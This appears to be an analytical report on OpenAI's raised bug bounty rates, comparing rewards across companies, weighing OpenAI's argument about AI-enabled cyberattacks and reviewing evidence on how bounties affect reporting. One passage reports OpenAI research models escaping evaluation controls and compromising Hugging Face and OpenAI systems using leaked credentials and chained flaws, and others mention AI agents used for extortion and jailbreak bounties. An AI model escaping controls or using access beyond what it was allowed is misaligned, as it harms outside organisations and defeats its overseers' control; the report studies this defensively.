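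Apple's published categories include no separate reward for prompt injection or jailbreaks. But Apple says that it sets rewards for exploit chains by the outcome, "regardless of the specific route through the system", and that it will consider serious flaws outside its categories. If hidden instructions made Private Cloud Compute release another user's requests, a researcher could reasonably argue for the $250,000 reward. Apple might not agree, because its examples all concern conventional attacks.

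OpenAI pays for jailbreaks mainly through private campaigns, which have covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. It offered $25,000 for a universal GPT-5 jailbreak, more than three times its maximum for prompt injection. The difference makes sense if OpenAI considers help with a biological weapon far worse than the theft of one person's email, though agents with access to email are already widely used.

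Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have also offered rewards for flaws in AI products or for jailbreaks. The amounts they advertised in 2025 are a poor guide to rates at the end of 2026, since Google changed its Chrome rates twice between May and October. It is therefore unclear whether $7,500 for a prompt injection is low compared with what other AI companies offer, though it is low by the standards of OpenAI's own security program.

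### What the programs pay in total

Google paid $17.1 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and has paid more than $81 million since 2010. Its 2025 payments averaged about $22,900 for each of the 747 researchers it rewarded. Apple's payments averaged roughly $44,000 per researcher, but over nearly six years, and several reports earned $500,000 each. These averages are not comparable with OpenAI's average of $590.95 per finding, because one researcher may report many flaws.

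Google paid about 139 times as much in bug bounties in 2025 as the $123,000 that OpenAI would have spent in a year at its spring 2026 average. Google has far more products, so one of its smaller programs makes a better comparison. SecurityWeek reports that Google's Android and devices program paid over $2.9 million in 2025. That is about 24 times OpenAI's estimated spending. Even if every OpenAI payment quadrupled and the number of findings stayed the same, OpenAI would spend about $490,000 a year, or about a sixth of the Android figure.

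A company can pay less for each flaw and still spend more overall if researchers report enough of them. Google cut its Chrome rewards in May 2026 but still expected to pay more in total that year than in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

Some companies have also restricted access to their rewards. Since June 2026, Apple has capped the number of reports a researcher can submit through its portal and imposed a 30-day cooling-off period, though researchers can ask for a higher quota (Mendes, 2026, *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*). Google has temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). GitHub has split its program into a public and a private part (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). These limits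 may matter more than the reward rates to a researcher with many small findings.

### Were OpenAI's earlier rates low?

Punto Informatico wrote that OpenAI's rewards had been rather low compared with its competitors'. The 2025 rates support this for ordinary critical flaws. In March 2025, OpenAI offered up to $6,500 for a critical flaw, while Google offered up to $7,000 for a basic report showing that memory corruption existed in the best-contained part of Chrome and up to $25,000 for one in the most exposed part.

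The judgment applies less well to OpenAI's maximum reward, which was $100,000 after March 2025. By 3DTested's figures, the chipmaker Intel offered the same maximum and AMD, another chipmaker, offered $30,000. Microsoft's maximum was 2.5 times OpenAI's, and Meta's was three times OpenAI's. OpenAI's maximum was modest for a company with so many users, but not unusual.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's ordinary rates also compared better with Chrome's than they had before, because Google had cut the basic Chrome reward to $500. OpenAI then raised its own rates. In March 2025, Chrome's maximum for a controlled write was almost 14 times OpenAI's maximum for a critical flaw. OpenAI now pays $30,000 for a critical flaw, one and a half times the $20,000 Google pays for a controlled write in Chrome. Google's cut and OpenAI's increase each account for about half of that change in relative terms.

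The $100,000 base for exceptional findings has not changed, so researchers who can build a complete attack on a browser or a phone still have a strong financial reason to work on Google's or Apple's products. The increase matters more to researchers who find single flaws in online services. OpenAI used to pay them less than Google would for a basic Chrome report, and now pays them more than Google does for most serious Chrome flaws.

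## OpenAI's argument from AI-enabled attacks, and the evidence for it

OpenAI argues that attackers will soon have AI models good enough to find and use the flaws in most companies' systems, and that companies must fix those flaws first. Good evidence supports several steps of the argument. But OpenAI developed the argument mainly to explain its automated defenses, and it supports those defenses better than it supports higher bounties.

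### Where OpenAI made the argument

Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, reported for TechRadar that OpenAI was raising its rewards "as AI attack worries grow". The sentence in Hale's title heads an OpenAI web page, *The defender’s window is closing*, which was online by September 2026. The page describes the Defense Factory, OpenAI's automated operation for continuously finding, validating and fixing vulnerabilities, and does not mention rewards for outside researchers.

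The bounty announcement seems to have made a simpler argument. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI wanted to encourage independent researchers to find vulnerabilities in its software, and that the program complements the Defense Factory, but does not mention attacks by AI. On the same day, OpenAI announced its next security sprint, a short period in which staff and partners focus on finding and fixing the company's own flaws, and said it was also improving the bounty program. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) also covered the sprint and the rewards together.

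OpenAI's AI argument is therefore about its security work as a whole and applies to the bounty only indirectly. The press had grounds for connecting the two. OpenAI had justified its March 2025 increase by predicting more persistent adversaries. Twelve days before the new rewards, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described "a limited opportunity" to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. But this general warning does not explain why rewards had to quadruple rather than, say, double.

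### The steps

The fullest versions of the argument are on the Defense Factory page, in OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for other companies, and in Brockman's *The Defender’s Window*, a blog post by one of OpenAI's founders. Together they run as follows:

1. Agents can carry on long attacks using open-weight models, which are AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.
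2. These agents can combine several weaknesses into one serious attack.
3. They work faster than people can find and patch the same flaws.
4. Defenders are ahead for now, because they can show agents their own code and can use stronger models.
5. Defenders should use this time to find and fix their flaws before attackers can.

OpenAI acts on the conclusion by using its own automation, working with partner firms and paying outsiders. The argument does not show how much OpenAI should spend on each.

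### Long attacks with open-weight models

A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious requests and close an attacker's account. Nobody can do this when the attacker has downloaded a model and runs it privately, which is why OpenAI warns mostly about open-weight models.

Such models can already find serious flaws. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes an example. A researcher kept an existing system for finding flaws and changed only the model, to GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.AI. The new model directed the whole search, found a flaw that had been in the software for 18 years and produced a proof of concept. The researcher then had to guide further analysis by hand to establish how far an attacker could exploit the flaw.

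That still falls short of a long attack on a company. A model can fail many times without consequences when it is searching code, but it may set off an alarm when it probes a live system.

Criminals and spies have used AI agents for real attacks, but the best-documented cases involved a hosted model. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work in the second campaign, although the AI's output sometimes included false findings.

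These cases are good evidence that agents can carry out most of an attack, but weaker evidence about open-weight models. The lack of equally well-documented cases with open-weight models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Anthropic could see what these attackers did because they used its service, and no company can observe a model running on an attacker's own computers in the same way.

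### Combining weaknesses

OpenAI's main example of agents combining weaknesses is a July 2026 accident with its own models. The research models escaped the controls on an evaluation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the playbook, the models used exposed credentials and several vulnerabilities to extend their access from one connected system to another. Brockman adds that they penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and that the weaknesses ranged from previously unknown flaws to login details that had leaked online.

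This is strong evidence that agents can combine weaknesses. The systems were real, one of the two companies had no part in the test, and Brockman says the models acted autonomously. He also admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

The incident is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because the models belonged to one of the world's leading AI companies. OpenAI calls them research models, which implies that it had not yet released them to the public when they escaped. Brockman treats the incident as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do in the coming months, but whether that forecast proves right depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

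If the forecast is right, it affects how much OpenAI should pay for different flaws. A minor flaw earns a small bounty because an attacker can do little with it alone. Once agents can easily combine minor flaws, each is worth more to an attacker than its severity tier indicates. Brockman gives a small example from his own website, which is simple. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 issues there in about 15 minutes. Many were probably harmless on their own, but he could imagine an attacker combining them with others.

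### Attacks at machine speed

People are slow compared with agents. OpenAI took seven days to make a first fix for the Codex flaw that BeyondTrust reported, and 45 days to add stronger protections. Those times are reasonable for a company, but an agent that had found the same flaw could have exploited it that whole time.

Attackers also have less to do. OpenAI has to find the team responsible for a flaw, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else and install it everywhere. An attacker can skip all of that and stop searching after finding one route that works.

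Agents also speed up repairs. After finding the 13 issues on Brockman's website, the model fixed them in about an hour. According to the OpenAI playbook, the financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days by using agents to find and patch them while people reviewed the changes. The playbook therefore claims only that "human-only response cannot keep pace."

This step is a good argument for automating repairs but a rather poor one for bounties, because triage alone may take two business days, even for the most severe reports. If an attacker needs only hours, a bounty helps only when a researcher finds the flaw well before the attacker does.

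### How long the defenders' lead may last

Brockman wrote in the summer of 2026 that open-weight models were "only a few months behind the frontier", meaning the strongest existing models, in their cyber capabilities. That October, the research group Epoch AI gave a more exact estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Its estimate fits Brockman's account, and Epoch AI does not sell security products.

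If the gap stays at six to seven months, the window that OpenAI describes as closing would instead move forward, and companies would face repeated deadlines. If only the strongest models could find a flaw on 2 November 2026, open-weight models could find it by May or early June 2027. By then, the leading companies would probably have better models that find other flaws, and defenders would have another six to seven months to fix those. The six-week starter program in OpenAI's playbook would fit into the first of these periods several times.

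The web page's graph of the defenders' window is not evidence for any of this. In a note to the version titled OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, the company says the curves are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

A gap in months is also hard to translate into a difference in danger. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, a later model, produced 181 working exploits. If open-weight models improve as abruptly, a company that sees few attacks one month could see many more soon after.

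On the other hand, AISLE's *System Over Model* suggests that attackers may not need the best models to find flaws, because a well-designed system can make up for some of the difference between a weak model and a stronger one. AISLE, a security company, built a system that by default uses GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. It checks each file separately and can work through a thousand files in ten minutes from a laptop. The company tuned the system for memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs, so it would not necessarily find a mistake in ChatGPT's permissions.

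Both results can be true if finding a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. That would favor defenders, who can repair a flaw without first building an attack.

Defenders' other advantage is access to their own code. OpenAI can give its agents the code that runs on ChatGPT's servers, while attackers have to study those servers from outside. This advantage doesn't depend on defenders having better models than attackers, so it may last longer. Defenders lose it if someone steals the code, and they never had it for open-source software, which everyone can read.

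Many companies share OpenAI's concern. At the end of August, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that more than 100 organizations had warned that AI could speed up attacks faster than defenders can respond. The number of signatories later reached 156, according to the playbook. The list in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* includes banks, carmaker General Motors and Hugging Face itself, but also many firms that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Their agreement adds little evidence about when attacks will increase, and the playbook's call to act "before AI-enabled attacks become widespread" implies that they were not yet widespread.

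### OpenAI's earlier sprint and the Defense Factory

OpenAI began its own response with what it called an internal code red. It assigned more than 250 people from its security, product and research teams to examine over 100 service areas, and gave the work priority over everything except critical business operations. On the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues.

The Defense Factory grew out of this sprint. Agents build an inventory of OpenAI's systems and search them for possible flaws. They try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the software, find the team that owns the affected system and prepare a patch. People review important changes before they go into use, and OpenAI then aims to retest the repaired system.

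The results show where the difficulty now lies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings that OpenAI identified as duplicates | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced in running software | 19.5% |
| False positives remaining after that test | 0.81% |
| Assignments that the receiving team accepted | 90.6% |
| Fixes that OpenAI had to roll back | 0.53% |

If the first two percentages are shares of the same total, 1,000 findings would include 370 duplicates and only 195 flaws that agents could reproduce. Some of the findings that agents couldn't reproduce may still be real, because a test can also fail when the copy of the software lacks something it needs. OpenAI had trouble telling these from false findings at first. Its agents' severity ratings also changed with the wording of their instructions. OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it had become better at removing duplicates.

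OpenAI charts five full weeks of completed work on selected urgent and high-priority findings, but warns that recording a finding as complete does not prove that anyone independently verified the deployed repair. Follow-up checks found patches that engineers had added to the code but that had not reached all of OpenAI's systems. An attacker could still exploit such a flaw even though the company's records showed it as closed.

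The false-positive rate is impressively low, so engineers can usually trust a finding that has passed the test. But the rate covers only the flaws that the agents found. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many they missed, which would be very hard to do from inside the company.

### 948 Linux flaws for $1.2 million

Two days after raising its rewards, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes how its models found and patched flaws in the Linux kernel. Linux is an operating system that many of the world's servers use. In a single run of an automated system, some agents looked for code likely to contain flaws and others analyzed it. Later stages checked each flaw, assessed whether an attacker could exploit it and wrote a patch. The run validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million.

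That comes to about $1,266 per flaw. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives roughly $1,280, presumably because the total is rounded. Kovacs also reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model and that its agents built working exploits for all 948 flaws. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If those discussions began before the run, OpenAI found about 632 flaws that were not already public, at roughly $1,900 each. That is still very cheap for a working exploit against such an important program. However, the figure excludes the cost of the staff who built the system and the time that Linux's maintainers need to review hundreds of patches.

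The run supports OpenAI's argument by showing that long-established software can still contain hundreds of serious flaws and that a strong model can find them in bulk. It also makes the deadline more concrete. If open-weight models match this ability in six or seven months, anyone with enough money could repeat the search, and computers without the patches would be exposed.

### Cathedral and Hacktron

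For its next sprint, OpenAI has brought in Cathedral Systems, a security firm whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams and use its models. OpenAI says Cathedral will contribute "differentiated expertise and approaches to finding weaknesses". Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive and co-founder, expects the work to include testing fixes as well as finding flaws.

Unlike a bounty, this arrangement lets OpenAI choose which systems Cathedral examines, including ones that it would never open to the public. The researchers can also ask the engineers how a system is supposed to work instead of guessing from outside. When they find a weakness in the design, they can help change it, while a bounty researcher normally reports one flaw and moves on. OpenAI also partners with Hacktron, another security firm. Working directly with a firm lets OpenAI agree on targets and access in advance,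 which it cannot do with an anonymous researcher on Bugcrowd.

A bounty is also open to anyone, including people OpenAI would never have thought to hire, and OpenAI pays only if they find something. A partner has a limited number of researchers with limited time. The November sprint announcement sensibly combines the two approaches, since a sprint can examine selected systems in depth while the bounty keeps people examining public products afterwards.

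### If models find flaws so cheaply, why pay outsiders more?

On price alone, OpenAI should spend the extra bounty money on more runs like the Linux one instead of on higher rewards. The $30,000 it now offers for a critical flaw in a core product would pay for finding about 24 kernel flaws at $1,266 each. The whole Linux run cost almost ten times the $123,000 that OpenAI would have paid in bounties in a year at its spring 2026 average.

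OpenAI has also argued that finding flaws is no longer the main problem. Its *Daybreak securing the world*, about a program that gives defenders access to OpenAI's cyber models, describes defenders as overwhelmed by the number of vulnerabilities found. *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, also from OpenAI, gives the goal as fixing flaws faster, not just finding more. Higher bounties lead to more reported flaws, all of which someone has to fix.

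AI has two opposite effects on what OpenAI should pay for a bug report. If attackers can find a flaw sooner, OpenAI gains more from hearing about it first, so it should be willing to pay more. But the same models help researchers find the flaw with less work, so OpenAI may need to pay less. The threat from AI therefore does not by itself determine whether a company should raise or cut its rewards. Google cut its basic Chrome reward in May 2026, while OpenAI raised its rates in November.

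One possible reply is that outsiders look for flaws in different ways. The Defense Factory relies on OpenAI's own models, and running them again may not reveal a type of flaw they tend to miss. A researcher can use another company's model, or no model, and may know some obscure technology better than anyone at OpenAI. This reply is weaker when outsiders use OpenAI's models too, as XBOW did for its record Chrome exploit, because the variety then has to come from the people directing the model and the systems they build around it.

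Testing live services is a better reason. OpenAI's agents reproduce flaws in isolated copies of its software, and the company began with services it could run repeatedly in isolation. A copy may differ from the real service in its settings or in its connections to other companies' products. The flaw BeyondTrust found in Codex involved its connection to GitHub. Several of the problems on Brockman's website were in the settings of outside services rather than in its own code. Some patches also reach the code but not every system, so a researcher who tests the live product may find a flaw that OpenAI's records list as fixed.

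The cost of finding kernel flaws is a poor guide to the cost of finding problems like these. Agents can read all of Linux's code and run any number of copies without disturbing anyone. A similar search of ChatGPT would have to cover many connected services, some belonging to other companies, and could affect real users if it went wrong. Finding each flaw might cost much more than $1,266, though OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its own products.

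Outside reports can also help OpenAI judge its automation. When a researcher finds a serious flaw in a system that the Defense Factory has already searched, OpenAI learns that its agents missed something and can look for similar mistakes elsewhere. This may be more useful than fixing the single flaw. Large rewards also make more sense as the automation improves, because fewer serious flaws should remain, each harder to find, and OpenAI would pay only for those its own search had missed.

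Competition is another reason to raise rewards, because OpenAI has to attract researchers who could look for flaws in Chrome or iPhones instead. Criminal buyers may also compete for some flaws. Cheap automated searching does not remove this competition if the best researchers find flaws that AI agents cannot. This argument also depends on how strongly those researchers respond to higher rewards.

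I don't think OpenAI should leave live testing and the discovery of missed flaws to automation alone, and both are good reasons to keep a bounty program. They justify paying generously for serious flaws that OpenAI's agents would not have found, but not paying $30,000 for one the agents would have found the following week. However, OpenAI cannot always tell which kind of flaw it has when a report arrives.

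### Other reasons for the increase

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it earns money when other companies take the threat of AI-enabled attacks seriously. The Defense Factory page ends by inviting companies to apply for OpenAI's cyber models, install its security plugin and speak to their account team. Its partners have announced more than 35 products and services that use the models. This doesn't make the threat less real, but it does mean that OpenAI's accounts of its own success are partly advertisements.

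The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a more immediate reason to act. Its models had broken out of its own systems and into another company's, so it needed to repair its defenses and restore confidence in them. The November increase does not closely address that failure, because the models escaped through research infrastructure and the new maximum for critical flaws applies to core products. The code red, the Defense Factory and the work with partner firms address it more directly.

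Low earlier bounties may explain the increase just as well. OpenAI's ordinary bounty ranges had apparently changed little in more than three years, so it had reason to raise them even without a new threat.

OpenAI raised the ranges that had fallen behind and left its maximum for exceptional findings alone, which fits this explanation. It also fits the fear that agents will combine lesser flaws into serious attacks, which would make medium and high findings more valuable than before. The low tier might help to separate the two explanations. If OpenAI were mainly worried about combinations, it would have some reason to pay more for low-severity flaws too, but it left them out of the average it announced.

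## Whether higher rewards bring in more serious flaws

The increase improves security only if it leads people to report serious flaws that OpenAI would otherwise have learned of later or not at all. Studies of other programs suggest that higher rewards modestly increase the total number of reports. The best evidence on serious flaws comes from Google and is more encouraging, but it is based on small numbers.

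A higher reward can attract people who were not looking for flaws before, draw researchers away from other products such as Chrome or the iPhone, or persuade someone who already has a flaw to report it instead of selling it or keeping it. OpenAI benefits in all three cases, but the public doesn't benefit equally. A researcher who moves from Chrome to ChatGPT leaves Chrome a little less well tested, while one who reports a flaw instead of selling it keeps it from an attacker.

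### Four times the money, perhaps a quarter more reports

Economists describe this kind of response with the elasticity of supply, which here is the percentage change in the number of reports for a 1% change in the reward. If the elasticity is 1, raising rewards by 10% increases the number of reports by about 10%.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated how the number of valid reports changes with the average bounty for companies that run their programs on HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd. Ng worked at HackerOne, which gave the study access to private as well as public programs. The data contain over 3,800 monthly observations of individual programs from August 2014 to January 2020. The estimate allows for the program's age, the speed of its fixes, and the company's industry, revenue and fame. For the median program, which received four valid reports a month, the elasticity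 was between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a 10% higher bounty went with about 1% to 2% more valid reports.

Suppose that elasticity stays the same however large the increase. Multiplying rewards by four then multiplies reports by 4 raised to the power of the elasticity:

**4^0.1 ≈ 1.15 and 4^0.2 ≈ 1.32**

A program that received 100 reports would receive between 115 and 132 after quadrupling its rewards. If it used to pay $1,000 per report, its total cost would rise from $100,000 to between $460,000 and $528,000, because it would also pay four times as much for the 100 reports it would have received anyway. Each additional report would cost between about $13,000 and $24,000. That is far too much for a minor flaw but well worth paying for one that exposes millions of conversations, so whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how serious the additional flaws are.

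The study has no measure of severity, so it can't show whether higher rewards bring in more serious flaws. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that this omission probably makes their elasticity estimate too low. Companies pay more for serious flaws, which are rarer, so a month with a high average bounty may have few reports even if the company's rates have not changed. Sridhar and Ng used statistical techniques to separate cause from effect for the speed of fixes and the number of new programs, but not for the bounty, so the study is better evidence about how bounties and reports vary together than about what happens when a company quadruples its rates.

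Still, higher bounties may draw only a weak response, since researchers also work for reputation, experience and a sense of doing good. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses an economic model in which a researcher weighs the bounty plus the gain in reputation against the effort of searching. If a report brings $5,000 in cash and a gain in reputation worth another $5,000, quadrupling the cash multiplies the total by only 2.5, from $10,000 to $25,000.

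### Google's increase in 2024

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because Google raised many of its rewards at once. The researchers, all affiliated with Google Research, studied the program for Google's online services, which are more like ChatGPT than Chrome is. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for its most sensitive services, called Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. It did not raise the rewards for its least important services.

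The researchers counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. The data cover the 18 months before the increase and the first six months after it.

| Type of flaw | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | About 10 | About 16 | About 0.25 |
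| Exceptional report quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | Above 1 |
| Tier 0 services | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |

The figure for all vulnerabilities looks almost the same as the HackerOne estimate, but Wang and colleagues calculated it differently, by dividing the 37% rise in flaws by the 177% rise in the average payment. Applying the power formula used above to the same data gives an elasticity of about 0.31. At that elasticity, quadrupling the reward would increase reports by about 53%.

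The Tier 0 result is very large but uncertain, because it is based on only six flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4, which is too wide for any forecast. Google also changed how its reward table described its groups of services that July, so some of the 20 flaws might have been labeled differently a few months earlier.

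Severity is a safer guide for OpenAI because it describes what an attack can do rather than which service it affects. The number of serious flaws reported to Google rose by more than half after it raised its rewards. This is a useful gain, though tests for a sudden change in July could not rule out chance.

Average payments are also an imperfect measure of a program's generosity, because they rise when researchers find more serious flaws. In two other Google programs, whose posted rewards had changed little since 2022, the average payment rose 76% over the same period. The number of flaws found through those programs rose only 11%, which supports the view that the reward increase had some effect.

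Google launched a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted researchers. When Wang and colleagues excluded all the cloud flaws from their analysis, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports remained.

In the study, people who had taken part before the increase found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more exceptional reports after it, so the money seems to have redirected their efforts. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Very few had come from Google's other programs. Some may have had experience in Apple's or Microsoft's programs, but this can't be determined from the data.

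Total findings kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports tapered off later that year. Perhaps researchers had found the easier ones by then. If the same happens at OpenAI, the first few months under the new rates will make the increase look more effective than it is.

### What could be different at OpenAI

Google tripled its highest reward, while OpenAI left its own at $100,000 before bonuses. The most striking part of Google's result is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI will receive more exceptional findings. The result may be better evidence about ordinary critical findings, because Google's average payment for a Tier 0 flaw rose from about $7,400 to $16,600, and OpenAI's new critical range could cover both amounts.

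A company that raises its rewards alone should also gain more than one whose competitors raise theirs too. Wang and colleagues knew of no major increase at competing programs during their study. OpenAI's increase came less than three weeks after Google raised its Chrome rates, so it may have attracted fewer researchers than it would have otherwise.

However, OpenAI needs to attract only a few people. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7% of researchers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. HackerOne's program managers told them that newcomers want exposure and care little about the size of the reward, while the best researchers have other offers and care more. According to Oyama and colleagues, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, similarly said that cutting a reward puts off some highly skilled professionals. If that is right, an elasticity averaged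 over all researchers underestimates how strongly the most useful ones respond.

The age of OpenAI's program is a disadvantage. In the HackerOne data, programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median was four. Researchers find the easy flaws first. OpenAI's continuing product releases should offset some of this decline, but part of any increase in rewards may only keep the number of reports from falling.

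AI makes all these estimates less reliable. The HackerOne data end in January 2020, and the main Google data in December 2024. A student with ten free hours a week can't search for forty when a company quadruples its rewards, but someone whose main expense is running an AI model can expand the search as soon as it is profitable. Suppose a search costs $2,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a critical flaw. At a reward of $4,000, it brings in $800 on average and loses money. At $16,000, it brings in $3,200 on average, and the researcher has good reason to run it again on the next feature. An increase in rewards could therefore produce a sudden response much larger than 32%.

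More searching will not find proportionally more new flaws, though, because people who run similar models on the same product will often discover the same ones. Similarly, when more researchers joined bounty programs during the COVID-19 pandemic, duplicates of valid reports increased disproportionately, according to work by Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues that Oyama and colleagues summarize.

Attackers have the same AI models as researchers. In the race that Oyama and colleagues model, both groups try to find the same severe flaws, and each person's chance of being first depends on their effort compared with everyone else's. Suppose ten researchers and five attackers all work equally hard. The attackers win a third of the races. If the researchers double their effort, the attackers win only about 19%. If AI lets the attackers double theirs too, they win a third again, but they would have won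 about 52% if the researchers had not responded. So a higher reward can be worth paying even if successful attacks do not become rarer.

### Reporting a flaw or selling it

Exploit brokers buy working attacks from the people who discover them, then resell them, often to governments and spyware companies. Some brokers publish what they will pay.

| Broker | What it wants to break into | Highest advertised price |
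|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero | Phones | $20 million |
| Crowdfense | Phones, by text message and without a click | $9 million |
| Crowdfense | WhatsApp or iMessage | $8 million |
| Crowdfense | iPhones | $7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android phones | $5 million |
| Advanced Security Solutions | Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp | $2 million |

SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports the $9 million offer from 2024 and notes that Crowdfense had offered at most $3 million in 2019. Red Hot Cyber attributes the price increase partly to demand and partly to better security.

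Brokers' public lists show the prices they advertise, and actual sale prices may be higher or lower. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades evidence about prices and marks these lists "offer only", below leaked invoices and well-sourced journalism. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive has suggested that competitors pay more than their outdated lists indicate.

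One real case involved much smaller sums. SecurityWeek reported in February 2026 that Operation Zero had acquired eight exploits from an executive at a US defense contractor. The executive went to jail, and the United States sanctioned the broker. According to the security company Rescana, the traced cryptocurrency payments between the broker and the executive totaled $1.3 million. That is about $162,500 per exploit, slightly less than OpenAI's largest possible payment. The executive had stolen the exploits, which may have lowered the price, and some payments may have gone untraced. Even so, anyone tempted by $20 million should expect far less money and a serious legal risk.

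Brokers want attacks that keep working. Crowdfense asks for "full-chains or previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to Security Affairs. ForkLog explains that brokers do not tell the affected company about the flaw, because a repair would make their purchase worthless. Fortune (2016) reported that the broker Exodus Intelligence offered sellers a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet. *What Is a Bug Worth?* notes that an exploit loses value over time if nobody can maintain it.

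A flaw in ChatGPT is a poor fit for this market because one fix on OpenAI's servers ends the attack everywhere. A broker can test a phone exploit on a phone in its own office, but it would have to test a ChatGPT exploit on OpenAI's live servers, where OpenAI might notice. A routine update could also accidentally break the attack the day after the sale.

Some buyers need a flaw to work for only a day, because criminals who can read a company's chats or steal its GitHub keys may have all they want before OpenAI reacts. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, argued in Sridhar and Ng's study that what criminals can earn from a flaw affects whether researchers report it. Stolen social media passwords sell for little, while access to bank accounts is easy to turn into cash. The study did find that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies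 in most other industries, though banks may have better security. ChatGPT conversations range from worthless to extremely sensitive, so the resale value of a flaw probably depends on whose conversations it exposes.

OpenAI doesn't have to match the brokers' prices, and Apple and Google don't match them. Apple's $2 million award is less than a third of what Crowdfense advertises for an iPhone, and Google's record Android payment in 2022, $605,000, was about an eighth of Crowdfense's current Android price. When brokers offer more, a bounty mainly influences people who would rather report a flaw but feel the company is taking advantage of them. An offer of $30,000 is much more likely to satisfy them than one of $6,500.

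Higher rewards do less to persuade researchers who withhold flaws out of fear. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading researchers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Since 2023, OpenAI has promised not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, so it had addressed much of that problem before it raised any rewards.

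### Whom the loyalty tiers favor

The loyalty bonus is worth at most 15%, which would bring only 1% to 3% more reports at an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. OpenAI presumably hopes instead to keep a few productive people from leaving. That hope is reasonable if the best researchers respond to pay as strongly as HackerOne's managers believe. HackerOne's chief executive at the time, Mårten Mickos, said that researchers need at least two or three years to earn a high reputation, so one who leaves is hard to replace.

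But Google's increase worked partly through a few very productive newcomers, and a loyalty bonus gives newcomers little or nothing on their first report. They may already be at a slight disadvantage, since *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) found preliminary evidence that, of two nearly identical bounty reports, the one from the researcher with the better reputation tends to fare slightly better. If OpenAI's reviewers have the same tendency, an established researcher could get both a more generous severity rating and the multiplier. OpenAI could reduce the problem by hiding researchers' names and loyalty tiers from whoever sets the severity.

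Loyal researchers also tend to return to what they know, and after a year on one product they may miss some of the same flaws that OpenAI's own engineers miss.

### What campaigns may leave untested

The evidence is stronger for the campaigns for new features. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the vulnerability market, built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, in which bounties work best on less mature software. A recently launched feature is less mature in this sense. Google's experience also suggests that researchers shift their attention when some targets start to pay more than others.

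After Google's increase, the share of flaws found in its ordinary services fell by about half, even though it had raised those rewards too. Some of the fall may be due to the new labels. But if researchers did move away from those services, OpenAI's campaigns could also draw them away from older parts of ChatGPT, which hold more users' data than a newly launched feature. OpenAI's own search of Linux showed that old code can still be unsafe.

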